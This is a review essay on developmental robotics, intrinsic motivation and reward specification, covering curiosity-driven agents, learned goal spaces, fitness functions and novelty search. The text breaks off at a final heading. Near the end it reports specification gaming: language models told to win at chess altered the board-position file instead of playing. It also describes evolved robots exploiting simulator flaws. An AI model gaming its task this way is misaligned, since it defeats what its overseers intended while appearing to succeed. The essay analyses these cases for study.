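Weng and colleagues listed open-ended learning, in which later skills build on earlier ones, among the defining properties of a developmental program. The playground robot, an AIBO, bit before it bashed, but it didn't use biting to learn bashing, and its designers had built both movements in. Harder skills will usually appear later even if the easier ones contribute nothing to them, so the order alone isn't evidence of open-ended learning. Oudeyer and colleagues say it remains an open question whether layered skills can organise themselves without explicit programming.

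Skills can support one another only if the robot keeps them. Merrick's architecture stored one behaviour policy at a time, and she proposed storing several as future work. Under the plasticity rule, connections fade within seconds unless movement renews them, so Der and Martius preserved the arm's wiping movements by saving copies of its weights, which a person could reload.

Reinforcement learning offers a more explicit method, in which a skill is stored as an "option". An option consists of a controller, the situations in which it can start, and the condition that ends it. Once a robot has learned an option, it can choose that option as if it were a single action and include it in a larger option. For example, a robot that can already fetch a ball only needs to learn when fetching is useful.

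Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and blocks that turn music on and off. The simulated agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker, and can use an object when both eye and hand are on it. Certain events count as salient, namely changes in light and sound. The first time one occurs, the program creates an option for bringing it about. The intrinsic reward for event $e$ is

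$$r^{\text{int}} = c\,\left[1 - P_e(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $c$ is a constant and $P_e$ is, roughly, how confidently the option's own model predicted the event. A surprising event earns a lot. As the agent practises, its predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so it turns to other events.

The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. Making it cry out from scratch takes 14 actions, including turning the light on to find the right block and off again afterwards. The agent learned to work the lights first and the monkey last, and once it had learned the easier skills, it needed few attempts to learn the harder ones. Chentanez and colleagues inspected the learned controllers and confirmed that the complex skills used the simple ones. In a second test, two agents received an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out. Averaged over 100 repetitions,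 the agent that also had intrinsic rewards learned much faster than the one without them.

That comparison changed two things at once, because only the agent with intrinsic rewards also built up skills. Barto and Şimşek later separated the two effects by comparing three agents. One used only basic actions, another learned skills without receiving intrinsic rewards, and the third learned skills and received intrinsic rewards. Learning skills helped greatly, but adding the intrinsic reward did not, and giving it a large weight slowed learning. The agent kept valuing events long after it had mastered them.

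An experiment in a simpler playroom rewarded improvements in the skills instead of surprise. Results averaged over 50 repetitions showed that this reward helped early on but later became a distraction.

The agent without intrinsic rewards could learn skills because the designers had given it a list of salient events. Whatever the agent was doing, the program used the experience to improve every skill on the list. In this playroom, then, the gain came from useful subgoals and a way to store the solutions, and curiosity contributed little. Barto and Şimşek object that a single task is an unfair test, since intrinsic rewards should help across many future tasks. The objection is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it.

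Soni and Singh, in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, moved the same method to a physical robot in a play area about 1.2 metres square, with a pink ball, a loudspeaker and a person. They gave the robot basic skills such as looking for the ball, walking to it and walking towards a sound. The salient events were getting the ball, reaching the sound, and reaching the sound with the ball. The extrinsic task was to fetch the ball and take it to the sound and then to the person, who rewarded the robot with a pat on the back.

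The robot became bored, in Soni and Singh's word, with reaching the sound, and then concentrated on bringing the ball there. This was harder because the ball kept rolling away and the robot had to find and capture it again. Learning these skills did not noticeably delay the extrinsic task. When Soni and Singh restarted the robot with the skills available, it soon worked out how to do the whole task and then repeated it fairly consistently.

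The physical robot did accumulate skills, though over only a few levels. Soni and Singh plot one sequence of successes for each condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The restarted robot's time also excludes the earlier run in which it learned the skills. The three salient events were the opening stages of the task, so the robot discovered how to reach and combine stages that the designers had already chosen.

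## Whether a developmental process is free of tasks and human bias

The AIBO that fetched a ball used a short list of salient events that its designers had written. A stricter developmental design would drop the list and compute the reward from the robot's own predictions alone. Marshall, Blank and Meeden, three of the four people who made the 2005 argument, had already tried this in simulation. In *An Emergent Framework for Self-Motivation in Developmental Robotics* (2004), they called their reward an innate bias but "not task-specific", although their robot learned the task they had hoped it would learn.

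### A robot that learned to track another robot

The robot stood in the middle of a circular arena and could only turn, left or right, at one of nine speeds. Its camera covered 120 degrees and produced an image of 40 by 10 brightness values. A second robot drove along the wall, filling about 16 of the 400 pixels when it was in view. At each step the program did the following:

1. It compared the new image with the image the network had predicted, and marked every pixel whose value was clearly higher than predicted.
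2. It averaged the positions of the marked pixels to get a single point, the error centroid.
3. It gave a reward of +1 if this point had moved towards the middle of the view since the last step, −1 if it had moved away, and 0 otherwise.

With $U_t$ for the set of marked pixels and $m$ for the middle of the view, the reward is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{p \in U_t} p, \qquad r_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(\lVert c_{t-1} - m\rVert - \lVert c_t - m\rVert\big)$$

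A reward of +1 made the network more likely to repeat its last turn in a similar situation, and −1 made it more likely to do the opposite. The network also kept learning to predict the next image. When it predicted an image perfectly, there was no centroid, and the robot turned at random.

Marshall and colleagues scored tracking by how far the moving robot was from the middle of the view, with 1.0 as a perfect score. In the run they describe in detail, the score started at about 0.50, passed 0.80 within 40 trials and peaked at about 0.87 on trial 44, then declined with growing swings until the run ended at trial 2,000. A tracker they had written by hand scored 0.92. Marshall and colleagues chose this run as typical of those that succeeded, and don't report how many failed.

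### Whether the reward contains the task

The reward is arguably task-independent because nothing in its formula refers to a robot, a wall or a moving object. Marshall and colleagues stress that the reward depends on what the robot expected to see, rather than directly on what it saw. They think the same mechanism should work with other senses and in richer surroundings.

The long decline in tracking supports them to some extent. A robot rewarded for tracking should have continued to track, but this one tracked less well as its predictions improved, so at some point the reward must have stopped favoring tracking. Marshall and colleagues compare the decline to habituation, as when a baby loses interest in a familiar sight, and expect that a more varied arena would have given the robot something new to attend to. But their description of the late trials also fits a simpler explanation. The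 marked pixels became few and scattered, so the centroid jumped about or vanished, and the reward became a poor guide for the robot's behavior. Tracking never recovered, and the arena contained little else for the robot to attend to.

A critic can start from the experiments' stated goal, which was to induce the robot to track the target. The critic's best evidence is in the draft that Marshall and colleagues submitted to the conference. The robot failed to learn reliable tracking in five tries with the error centroid as the reward. They suspected that the network predicted too well, so they stopped it from learning to predict by freezing the connections to its prediction units at random values. The robot then learned to track as well as it had in an earlier test that explicitly rewarded centring the target in the image.

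When the predictions are unrelated to the scene, the target shows up as the error, so the error centroid lies close to the target's centre. Marshall and colleagues confirmed that the two points were highly correlated. Rewarding the robot for centring its error then amounts to rewarding it for centring the target. To get the robot to track the target with prediction switched back on, Marshall and colleagues added randomness to its turns, a punishment for seeing no error, and a stationary second robot to make the arena more complicated.

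So prediction wasn't what made the robot track. It was an obstacle to tracking, and the rest of the reward did the work.

Both sides have a point because they are talking about different things. Let $R$ be the learning process with its reward, $B$ the body and $W$ the surroundings. The controller that results depends on all three:

$$\pi = F(R, B, W)$$

Marshall and colleagues claim that $R$ contains no task, but they paired it with a body that could only turn and an arena with one moving object, where very little except tracking could earn a steady reward. Taking the task out of the formula achieves little if the designer then picks the body $B$ and surroundings $W$ with the task in mind. A single arena can't show that $R$ is task-independent. Someone would have to keep $R$ fixed, change the body and surroundings, and find that the robot develops different behaviours worth having.

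The formula's preference for the middle of the view is also a human assumption. People turn their eyes towards whatever surprises them because human vision is sharp only near the centre of the retina. This robot's camera had the same resolution everywhere, so centring an object did not help the robot see it better. Centring does help keep a moving object in view, which is useful for tracking but not for learning in general.

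### Reflexes and sensors

Designers who leave the task out of the reward often put human knowledge elsewhere. Gadanho and Hallam, whose work Marshall and colleagues discuss, gave a simulated Khepera robot internal variables for energy, pain and restlessness. Finding food raised its energy, bumping into things caused pain, and standing still made it restless. The robot used these general-sounding motives only to decide when to switch between behaviours people had already programmed. The AIBO on the play mat also started with ready-made movements.

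How the sensors are encoded can determine just as much. For the tracking robot's camera, the simulator supplied "blobs", patches that stood for objects, instead of an ordinary picture, and the researchers converted them into the small greyscale image. The wall and floor added no clutter. With a real camera, every turn would shift shadows and textures across the whole view and produce errors everywhere. The error centroid landed on the other robot partly because the simulator had already separated objects from background, which is a very human way to divide up a scene.

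### Curiosity in games that people designed

The surroundings are harder to judge, because a designer may contribute a lot to them without meaning to. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. They used game scores only to measure results.

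The agents did better than random play in 75% of the Atari games with one way of encoding the screen and in 70% with another. Random play is a weak baseline, but some individual results are striking. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

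In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and what happens next harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. If the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent can already predict, so it avoids dying.

Burda and colleagues had to remove the end-of-episode signal that most game-playing programs receive, because it conveys much of the task even though it seems like a neutral technical detail. In Breakout, an agent that gets a point for every moment it stays alive will achieve a high score without any curiosity.

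Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matched the game scores so well because people designed the games. A good game designer rewards progress with new scenery, new enemies and new problems, so an agent that looks for novelty follows a path laid out for human players. If so, people still influenced what the agent learned, but by designing the environment instead of the reward. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute this to scores that had little to do with exploration or to agents that explored badly.

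The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have altered a game so that playing well led to duller screens and playing badly to more varied ones, then checked whether curious agents got worse at it. Their simulated physics experiments are a partial exception, because nobody had arranged a series of levels in them. A four-legged "ant" with eight joints developed something like walking, and an agent controlling a paddle learned to strike two balls. But the evidence for walking is a video, and people had designed the ant's body.

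Burda and colleagues also built the television problem into a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the farthest room and a television whose channel the agent could change. Without the television, agents that received both curiosity and a reward at the goal typically learned to reach it every time, while agents with only the goal reward never found it. With the television, learning was drastically slower, though some agents still reached the goal. They hadn't seen this problem in the games. Commercial games also suit a curious agent because they rarely contain a source of endless noise that the player can switch on at will.

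The results for the encodings are more encouraging, and suggest that a learner may need little human knowledge. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Passing the screen through a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well, although nobody had chosen those weights to represent paddles, walls or enemies. A third encoding kept the information needed to work out which action the agent had just taken. It beat the random network in 55% of the Atari games, and in Mario it carried over from a daytime level to a night-time one, whereas the random encoding did not. It rests on the assumption that what an agent can influence matters more than what it can't, but that assumption would make sense for nearly any body.

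### Goals that engineers supply and goals that robots learn

Some developmental robots set their own goals instead of following a reward from moment to moment. The robot picks a goal from its goal space, finds the earlier attempt whose result came closest, and repeats it with small changes. It stores the new result, which may help with a different goal. An engineer usually designs the goal space. For a robot arm and a ball, it might consist of the ball's two coordinates, in which case the engineer has already decided that the ball's position matters.

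In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), Péré, Sigaud and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a space that the program learned from images. A simulated arm with seven joints could pick up and move a ball in one scene and an arrow in another. Before the arm moved, the program learned to compress each picture of the object in different places into a few numbers, which served as the goal space.

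With all but one of the compression methods tested, the robot explored at least as well as it did with the engineered space. In one run, it moved the ball about 2,400 times with a learned space, compared with about 1,600 with the engineered one. The learned space didn't necessarily contain better concepts, though. The training pictures showed the object anywhere in a square, but the arm could only reach a circle inside it. The robot therefore often chose goals it couldn't reach, and while trying to reach them it pushed the object into new places. Giving the learned space more dimensions than it needed increased this effect.

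The experimenters also made the pictures. They placed the object at positions spread evenly over the scene and kept the arm out of view, so only the object's position (and the angle of the arrow) changed between pictures. Nearly any method that compresses such pictures will describe the object's position. The experimenters no longer wrote down the coordinates themselves, but their choice of pictures set the program up to find them.

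Adding a second object shows how much depends on that arrangement. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two learned goal spaces for an arm with one ball it could move and another that moved randomly and was beyond its control. In the "disentangled" space, each number mostly described one property of one ball, while in the "entangled" space, a single number could change when either ball moved.

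The robot could also divide its goal space into modules and practise mainly in those where it was making progress. In the disentangled space, it came to focus on the modules for the movable ball, and it explored as well as a robot with engineered coordinates. It had identified on its own which parts of the scene it could control. In the entangled space, every module included some of the wandering ball's random movement, and dividing the space into modules made exploration worse.

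These averages come from 20 runs of each method, but all 20 used the same learned space. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues did this to separate the effect of a good goal space from the difficulty of learning one, so the results don't show how often a robot would learn a good space on its own. The experimenters had again generated the training pictures, and they placed the two balls independently of each other, which was bound to suit a method that looks for independent factors. In a kitchen, a cup and its saucer usually move together, and a program might reasonably treat them as one object until somebody lifts the cup.

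### Why every learner needs a bias

A critic could always find human choices in developmental robots because, as Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, a learner with no built-in preferences learns nothing it can use. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

Suppose a robot has four yes-or-no sensors and must learn when to turn. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible situations and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules, since each rule says "turn" or "don't turn" for every situation. After the robot has learned the right answer in 12 situations, 16 rules still fit everything it has seen. Now it meets a thirteenth situation. Exactly eight of the remaining rules tell it to turn, and eight tell it not to. In general, with $N$ situations of which the robot has seen $n$,

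$$2^{N-n} \text{ rules fit, and } 2^{N-n-1} \text{ of them give each answer for any new situation.}$$

More examples reduce the number of rules that fit, but the remaining rules always fit the examples equally well. An unbiased robot can therefore only repeat what it has been taught. To respond to new readings, it needs a basis for choosing one rule over another, such as a preference for simple rules or for treating similar readings alike. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias.

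Bias can also be harmful. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point out that if people fix the language in which a program must state its concepts, a concept outside that language may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. This is close to the complaint of 2005, but it applies to any fixed language, human or not. They proposed that programs should extend their own language, using suggestions from several sources of knowledge. The program would still need some basis for choosing among the suggestions, so its designers would have moved the bias to a higher level.

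In their poster *Curiosity*, Meeden, Blank and Marshall summed up the developmental programme as giving robots "curiosity, but no knowledge". Taken literally, this can't be done. The reasonable aim is to replace biases that come from human bodies and concepts with biases that suit any learner, or at least the robot.

### What a designer with another body would build

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the designer had a very different body, such as an octopus's or a bat's, and ask which choices would change.

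| Built-in choice | Would a designer with another body make it? |
|---|---|
| Some preference among rules that fit the data | Yes, since no learner can generalise without one |
| Neighbouring sensors usually give similar readings | Probably, because of how light, sound and surfaces behave |
| What the robot can influence matters most | Probably, for any creature that acts |
| Objects vary independently of one another | Often, if it handles solid things |
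| Surprises belong in the middle of the view | Only if its own eyes had a sharp centre |
| Playing well leads to new scenery | Not necessarily, since this comes from what human players enjoy |

Under the thought experiment, many supposed human biases fall into a less harmful category. Pierce and Kuipers assumed that neighbouring sensors behave alike, but that assumption did not come from having human hands. Kaplan and Oudeyer (2010) describe a similar division in robot software, between a single general program (the kernel) and the many different sensorimotor spaces it explores and controls (the envelopes). A designer with another body should be able to write much the same kernel.

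The test's answers are guesses, because no octopus engineer exists to consult. The test also misses human concepts that come from culture rather than anatomy. Showing that a bias is anthropomorphic doesn't show that it is harmful, because a human choice can still suit the robot. For example, a preference for graspable objects suits a robot with a gripper.

### Boredom, curiosity and infancy

Developmental roboticists take their models from people more openly than most engineers do. In *Robot Self-Motivation*, Marshall, Blank and Meeden describe the robot's motives as a balance between "boredom" and "confusion". The words themselves are harmless, as are "comfort" and "overexcitement" in the 2005 paper. The mechanism isn't exclusively human, since many animals explore new things and stop responding to familiar ones.

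The idea of infancy is a more substantial borrowing from human life. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) traces it to Alan Turing's suggestion in 1950 that it might be easier to simulate a child's mind and educate it than to simulate an adult's. Many later researchers drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how children build their knowledge in stages. Johnston regards the resemblance to human development as an advantage, since it could help machines acquire common sense and fit in with human sensibilities. Someone who wants that has no reason to remove every human bias. The 2005 argument comes from the same field but favors removing such bias.

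Problems arise when designers copy a feature of infancy that exists because of the infant's body. Péré and colleagues had their program finish learning from pictures before the arm began to move, partly because young babies watch a great deal while they can do very little. A robot arm, however, can move from the start. Seeing the results of its own movements might have taught the program early on which parts of the scene it could control. Péré and colleagues also kept the stages separate because this made them easier to analyse, and they acknowledge that combining them would be a valuable next step.

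Another example in Johnston's survey is a 2007 proposal by Lee and colleagues. Their robot starts with restrictions on what it can sense and do, and the program lifts one whenever the robot has nothing more to learn at its current level. They suggest beginning with rough limb movements and adding touch, then hearing, then sight, and finally fine movements. Starting with less to learn may well help any robot, but it is much less obvious that a machine with a working camera and poor touch sensors should start using touch before sight. Researchers could test this order by trying others.

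### Whether to remove human judgement or add it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wants designers to build in as little as possible. In a 1999 passage that Johnston quotes, he argued that learning is easy when a program already represents the right features and hard when it doesn't. He wanted features "constructed automatically by machines rather than by people" and predicted that the field would spend decades on this.

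Sutton's best-known evidence comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he recalls that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook them. In 2025 he presented the OaK architecture, a plan for an agent that starts with nothing specific to its world and learns everything from experience after it is switched on. The agent would find features in its experience and set itself the problem of bringing them about. The plan depends on networks that can keep learning indefinitely without losing their abilities, and Sutton treats developing such networks as unfinished work.

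His history is limited evidence in the dispute about preset tasks, because the general methods succeeded at tasks that people had set. People chose to build programs that play chess and transcribe speech, and the rules of chess define what winning is. Like Nolfi's arena, this history supports leaving the solution to the learner, but it gives little guidance on who should choose the problem. Game-playing programs can also practise millions of times in simulation, while a physical robot has to wait for real events, such as a ball rolling to a stop.

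Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite approach in *OMNI* ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"). They start from a weakness of learning progress. A robot that has learned to stack two cups can keep making progress by stacking them slightly to the left, then slightly to the right, and so on without end. Each variation is new and learnable, but hardly any are worth the time. Since nobody has found a formula for what is worthwhile, they use a large language model to judge, because it has learned from human writing what people find interesting or dull.

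Their program combines the two signals. It estimates which tasks the agent is making progress on, and the language model screens out those too similar to what the agent can already do. In Crafter, a simple game of gathering materials and making tools, the researchers added many repetitive tasks to the useful ones. The agent guided by the language model learned more effectively than agents that picked tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

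The experiment is good evidence that the filter works, but the test favoured it, because people had decided which tasks were repetitive padding and the model that spotted them was trained on human writing. The result doesn't show that human interests are a good guide to everything a robot needs to learn. For example, people rarely write about how a particular gripper slips when its rubber pads get warm, because they don't need to know this to use their own hands, but a robot with that gripper would benefit from treating it as interesting.

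Later work uses the language model more widely. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model judges what is interesting and also writes the code for new simulated environments and their tests of success. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses such a model to choose which promising situations an agent should return to and explore further. Earlier versions made this choice with handwritten rules. In both cases, human ideas enter through the model's training text instead of an engineer's list, which makes them much broader and also harder to inspect.

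The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's examples mostly concern how a learner should represent and solve a problem, while *OMNI* concerns which problems a learner should work on. A robot could take its problems from a language model and still work out its own features for solving them. The positions conflict directly over a robot's first months, when it could be learning about its own sensors and motors. Human writing is least useful for that kind of learning, and learning progress already provides a usable signal.

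## What the contrast implies for specification

A robot's owner will eventually want it to do some things and not others, whether its problems come from an engineer, a language model or learning progress. A specification expresses that wish in a form the robot can use, such as a reward, a set of examples, an instruction or code. Specification tends to fail in different ways for task-oriented and developmental robots.

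Let $V(b)$ be how much people would value a behaviour $b$ if they saw all its consequences, and let $S(b)$ be the score a designer has written. Task-oriented training looks for

$$b^* = \arg\max_b S(b)$$

and fails if $b^*$ has a high score but a low value. A developmental robot acquires a whole repertoire through a process that contains neither $V$ nor $S$. The repertoire may include nothing that anyone wants. It may also include something dangerous, like the high-speed collisions with walls that Oudeyer and colleagues described in a robot seeking large prediction errors.

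A designer who notices that a score is wrong can rewrite it. But the colliding robot's reward formula may be working as intended, and the collisions violate no stated requirement.

### Degrees of specification

According to Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics*, artificial evolution can produce a robot's controller or body "given only a specification of the task". The detail in that specification varies greatly. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts the field's scoring rules into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about the solution. The table applies each class to a robot that should drive to a light. The tailored and aggregate examples come from that survey, and the others are similar illustrations.

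| Class of fitness function | Designer's knowledge | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching a teacher's motor commands |
| Behavioural | High | Turning towards the side with the brighter reading |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | At first driving without collisions, later approaching the light |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reaching the light, plus time spent facing it |
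| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reaching the light, first in an empty arena and later among obstacles |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reaching the light before a rival robot |
| Aggregate | Very low | Reaching the light |

Scores near the top of the table measure how the robot acts, while those near the bottom measure what it has accomplished. To make a robot avoid obstacles, for example, a designer might reward it for turning when its front sensors respond at close range. Nelson and colleagues point out that this teaches the robot only to turn when its sensors respond, which is narrower than learning to avoid obstacles. A bonus for getting closer to the light is less obviously restrictive, but it assumes that closer is better, which may be false in a building with walls and corridors.

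An aggregate score avoids these assumptions by counting only results, such as the number of objects a foraging robot has brought to its nest by the end of a trial. But if a random controller has one chance in 100,000 of bringing back any objects, a population of 100 with one trial each will need about 1,000 generations on average to produce a single success. Until then every controller scores zero, so selection cannot favor any of them. Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until the robots have at least a small chance of succeeding, then scoring only success or failure, with robots competing against one another.

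Nelson and colleagues prefer scores that contain little prior knowledge because they want evolution to find solutions that designers would not have thought of. Their evidence is suggestive. They cite four publications for the most complex behaviours, which combined three or four simpler ones, and three of those publications used scores with relatively little prior knowledge. Many experiments on simple homing and obstacle avoidance used elaborate scores. But they also say that most failed attempts probably went unpublished, so nobody knows how often scores with little prior knowledge failed.

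Their ordering separates robots that the 2005 definition groups together. The wall-following networks learned from a teacher's commands, which places them in the top row. Nolfi's score is tailored, since it gives partial credit for picking up a cylinder. People preset the task in both cases, but Nolfi left much more of the solution open. An intrinsic reward would come just below the bottom row because it doesn't even test for success. The ranking covers only the score, not what designers build in through the robot's sensors and surroundings.

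### A sound formula and a lucky winner

A designer who specifies less has fewer chances to prescribe a bad method, but the result depends heavily on the few things the score measures. Olsen and Fowles discovered this when they copied Nolfi's score for their 2003 replication. A robot earned 1 point for each trial in which it removed a cylinder from the arena, and 0.1 if it only picked one up. To save time, they cut the trials from 15 to seven, and networks achieved nearly maximum scores in very early generations. Olsen and Fowles watched the winners and saw that they just drove forward, grabbed any cylinder they ran into, and opened the gripper when they hit the wall.

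This usually failed. But in a population of 75 controllers all doing the same thing, one or two would find cylinders directly in front of them nearly every time. Suppose the method works in 40% of trials. The expected number of controllers that succeed at least six times out of seven is

$$75\left[7(0.4)^6(0.6) + (0.4)^7\right] \approx 1.4$$

With seven trials, a robot with a better method could not outscore the lucky ones, so selection did not favour it. Olsen and Fowles went back to 15 trials, where the expected number of robots that succeed at least 14 times by luck is only about 0.002.

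The formula counted removed cylinders, as intended, but with too few trials it also rewarded luck. Restoring the number of trials ended that reward but did not produce a better method. The hidden-layer networks never found one, and their best score in a generation was usually between 5 and 7.

In the same experiment, robots earned points in ways their designers had not intended. Some robots with memory "herded" cylinders by opening and closing the gripper very quickly as they drove. Each release put a cylinder that was sliding sideways back in front of the robot, which could push as many as three cylinders to the wall. The simulated gripper opened and closed instantly, and a dropped cylinder could overlap another. Neither is possible with a physical Khepera, so Olsen and Fowles expected the technique to be a disaster on one.

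The modular robots, which spun on the spot to find a wall, had a different gap in their training. Most of their score came from ordinary trials, which ended once a robot had removed one cylinder. In the longer trials, where a robot could earn more points by clearing the arena, it dropped the first cylinder over the wall and kept spinning.

### Rewards that experts write

Professionals might do better than Olsen and Fowles, who were students working with faulty software. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) studied how experts in reinforcement learning write reward functions. In their test problem, Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small simulated grid with food in one place and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the designer wants it to spend as much time as possible not hungry.

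The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, but a learning algorithm maximises the total over time. For example, a designer might give an agent 1 point for each step on which it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 if it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 if it is thirsty. Each number looks reasonable. But an agent that stays beside the water and never eats collects 0.9 points per step, while an agent that travels between food and water, with both needs met on 60% of its steps and thirst on the rest, collects only 0.6. The rewards therefore favour staying by the water and starving, even though the designer wanted the agent to travel between the two.

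Booth and colleagues also found that experts tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm by trial and error, and that the same reward could then be a poor choice for another. A reward function that works in the designer's own tests may therefore work partly because it was tuned to the algorithm used in them.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a specification as written but defeats its purpose. It also occurs when people state the task in ordinary language. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a strong engine, and some of the models altered the file that recorded the position instead of outplaying the engine. Robot foundation models also take instructions in words, but one trained purely by imitation is not rewarded in training for exploiting such a loophole. It is more likely to reproduce faults in the demonstrations,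 or in the quality scores that people attach to them. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, shows up only when conditions change.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

Since a score can mislead a learner, a designer might get better results by withholding it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in 2011. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze to a goal. One version of the search scored each controller by how close to the goal the robot finished. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each controller by how unusual its finishing position was:

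$$\rho(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert p(b) - p(b_i) \rVert$$

Here $p(b)$ is the robot's final position, and $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ are the $k$ other controllers, past and present, that finished nearest to it. In the harder of two mazes, the search for the objective succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40.

The maze contained dead ends close to the goal. A robot that drove into one scored well, while a robot that took the right route scored badly because it first had to move away from the goal. Novelty search also sent robots into the dead ends, but once many had finished there, another robot that did so scored little, and the search spread to other parts of the maze.

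This was a weakness in one score, and Nelson and colleagues had already warned about it when they questioned measuring straight-line distance among walls and corridors. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better guide. But to compute that distance, a designer must work out the route, which is most of what the robot was supposed to find. Novelty search did not require knowing the route, which is a more useful result than the weakness of one score.

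Critics reply that people still chose what counts as novel. Lehman and Stanley summarised a robot's behaviour by its finishing position, and the task was to finish in a certain place. They could instead have used its wheel speeds, or how long it spent near walls. A search for new sequences of wheel speeds could have gone on almost forever in the first corridor. The search also depended on the maze's outer wall. When they opened it, so that a robot could keep finding new positions outside, novelty search rarely reached the goal.

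The experiment also kept the objective as a test of success. Without a check for whether a robot had reached the goal, the successful controller would have counted as one more unusual finishing position among thousands. Reaching the goal is an aggregate specification, the sparsest class in the table, and is almost useless for selection at the start because every robot fails it. Novelty search dealt with this bootstrap problem by selecting for novelty until a robot passed the test.

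The review *Beyond black-box optimization* argues that a fitness function is never purely the user's own invention, since most experiments in evolutionary robotics face similar difficulties in similar set-ups. On that view, users can combine a general pressure, such as novelty, with a task-specific score. Scholarpedia treats combining novelty and fitness as a way of guiding evolution distinct from using either alone.

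### Choosing an internal reward by its results

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed a more systematic combination in 2009, which became known as the optimal reward problem. It separates what the designer wants from what the agent learns from. The designer states a fitness $F(h)$, which scores the agent's whole history $h$. The agent never sees this number during its life and learns from an internal reward $R$. The problem is to find the internal reward that leads to the highest fitness:

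$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{W \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim (A_R,\, W)}\left[F(h)\right]$$

The search tries many candidates $R$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$. For each candidate, it runs an agent $A_R$ for several lifetimes, each in surroundings $W$ drawn from a range $P$, and records the fitness of each lifetime. It then keeps the candidate with the best average fitness.

Singh and colleagues found that the best internal reward can differ from the fitness. In Hungry Thirsty, a task that Booth's group later used, fitness depended only on hunger, but the best internal rewards also depended on whether the agent was thirsty. The agent had a limited lifetime in which to learn, and rewarding it for drinking led it sooner to a state in which it could eat. A small reward for drinking therefore helps, but the 0.9 in the made-up example above would keep the agent at the water indefinitely.

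This gives intrinsic rewards a justification that doesn't depend on avoiding human choices. Curiosity is worth building in if curious agents are fitter across the environments they are likely to meet. But the designer now has to specify $F$, $P$ and $\mathcal{R}$. If $F$ measures the wrong thing, the search will find an internal reward that leads the agent to achieve the wrong thing very well. The search is also slow, because testing each candidate takes at least one complete lifetime of learning, which is practical on a grid but much less so on a physical arm.

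### Mixing rewards and limiting the search for skills

Designers more often skip that search and add the rewards together by hand:

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \tau\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

Weng's group did something similar with the SAIL robot, whose trainer already had "good" and "bad" buttons. In 2002, Huang and Weng combined a trainer's rewards and punishments with a value for novelty, so that the robot could learn even when nobody was pressing a button.

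The weight $\tau$ is part of the specification. Suppose a robot can earn 0.05 points per step by doing its task (1 point every 20 steps) and 0.02 per step, before weighting, by playing with a switch it hasn't mastered. The task earns more when $\tau = 1$, but when $\tau = 5$ the switch earns 0.10 per step and the robot neglects its task. Barto and Şimşek saw this kind of distraction in their playroom, where they tried weights of 1, 5 and 10.

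Their agent that learned skills without intrinsic rewards avoided this interference, because the "pseudo-rewards" that trained its stored skills played no part in its choice of what to do next. The drawback was that it didn't seek out chances to practise those skills, and learned only from what happened during its work.

A reward for distinct skills can produce many trivial variations, so other researchers let people restrict which skills a robot develops. In 2023, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana asked people to compare pairs of recorded behaviours and fitted a model to their choices. The program then searched for distinct skills only in the regions the model rated as desirable. A person using this method doesn't have to write a formula or name any skills. But people can compare only behaviours the robot has already produced, so the model's ratings of any others are extrapolations.

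### The purpose framework

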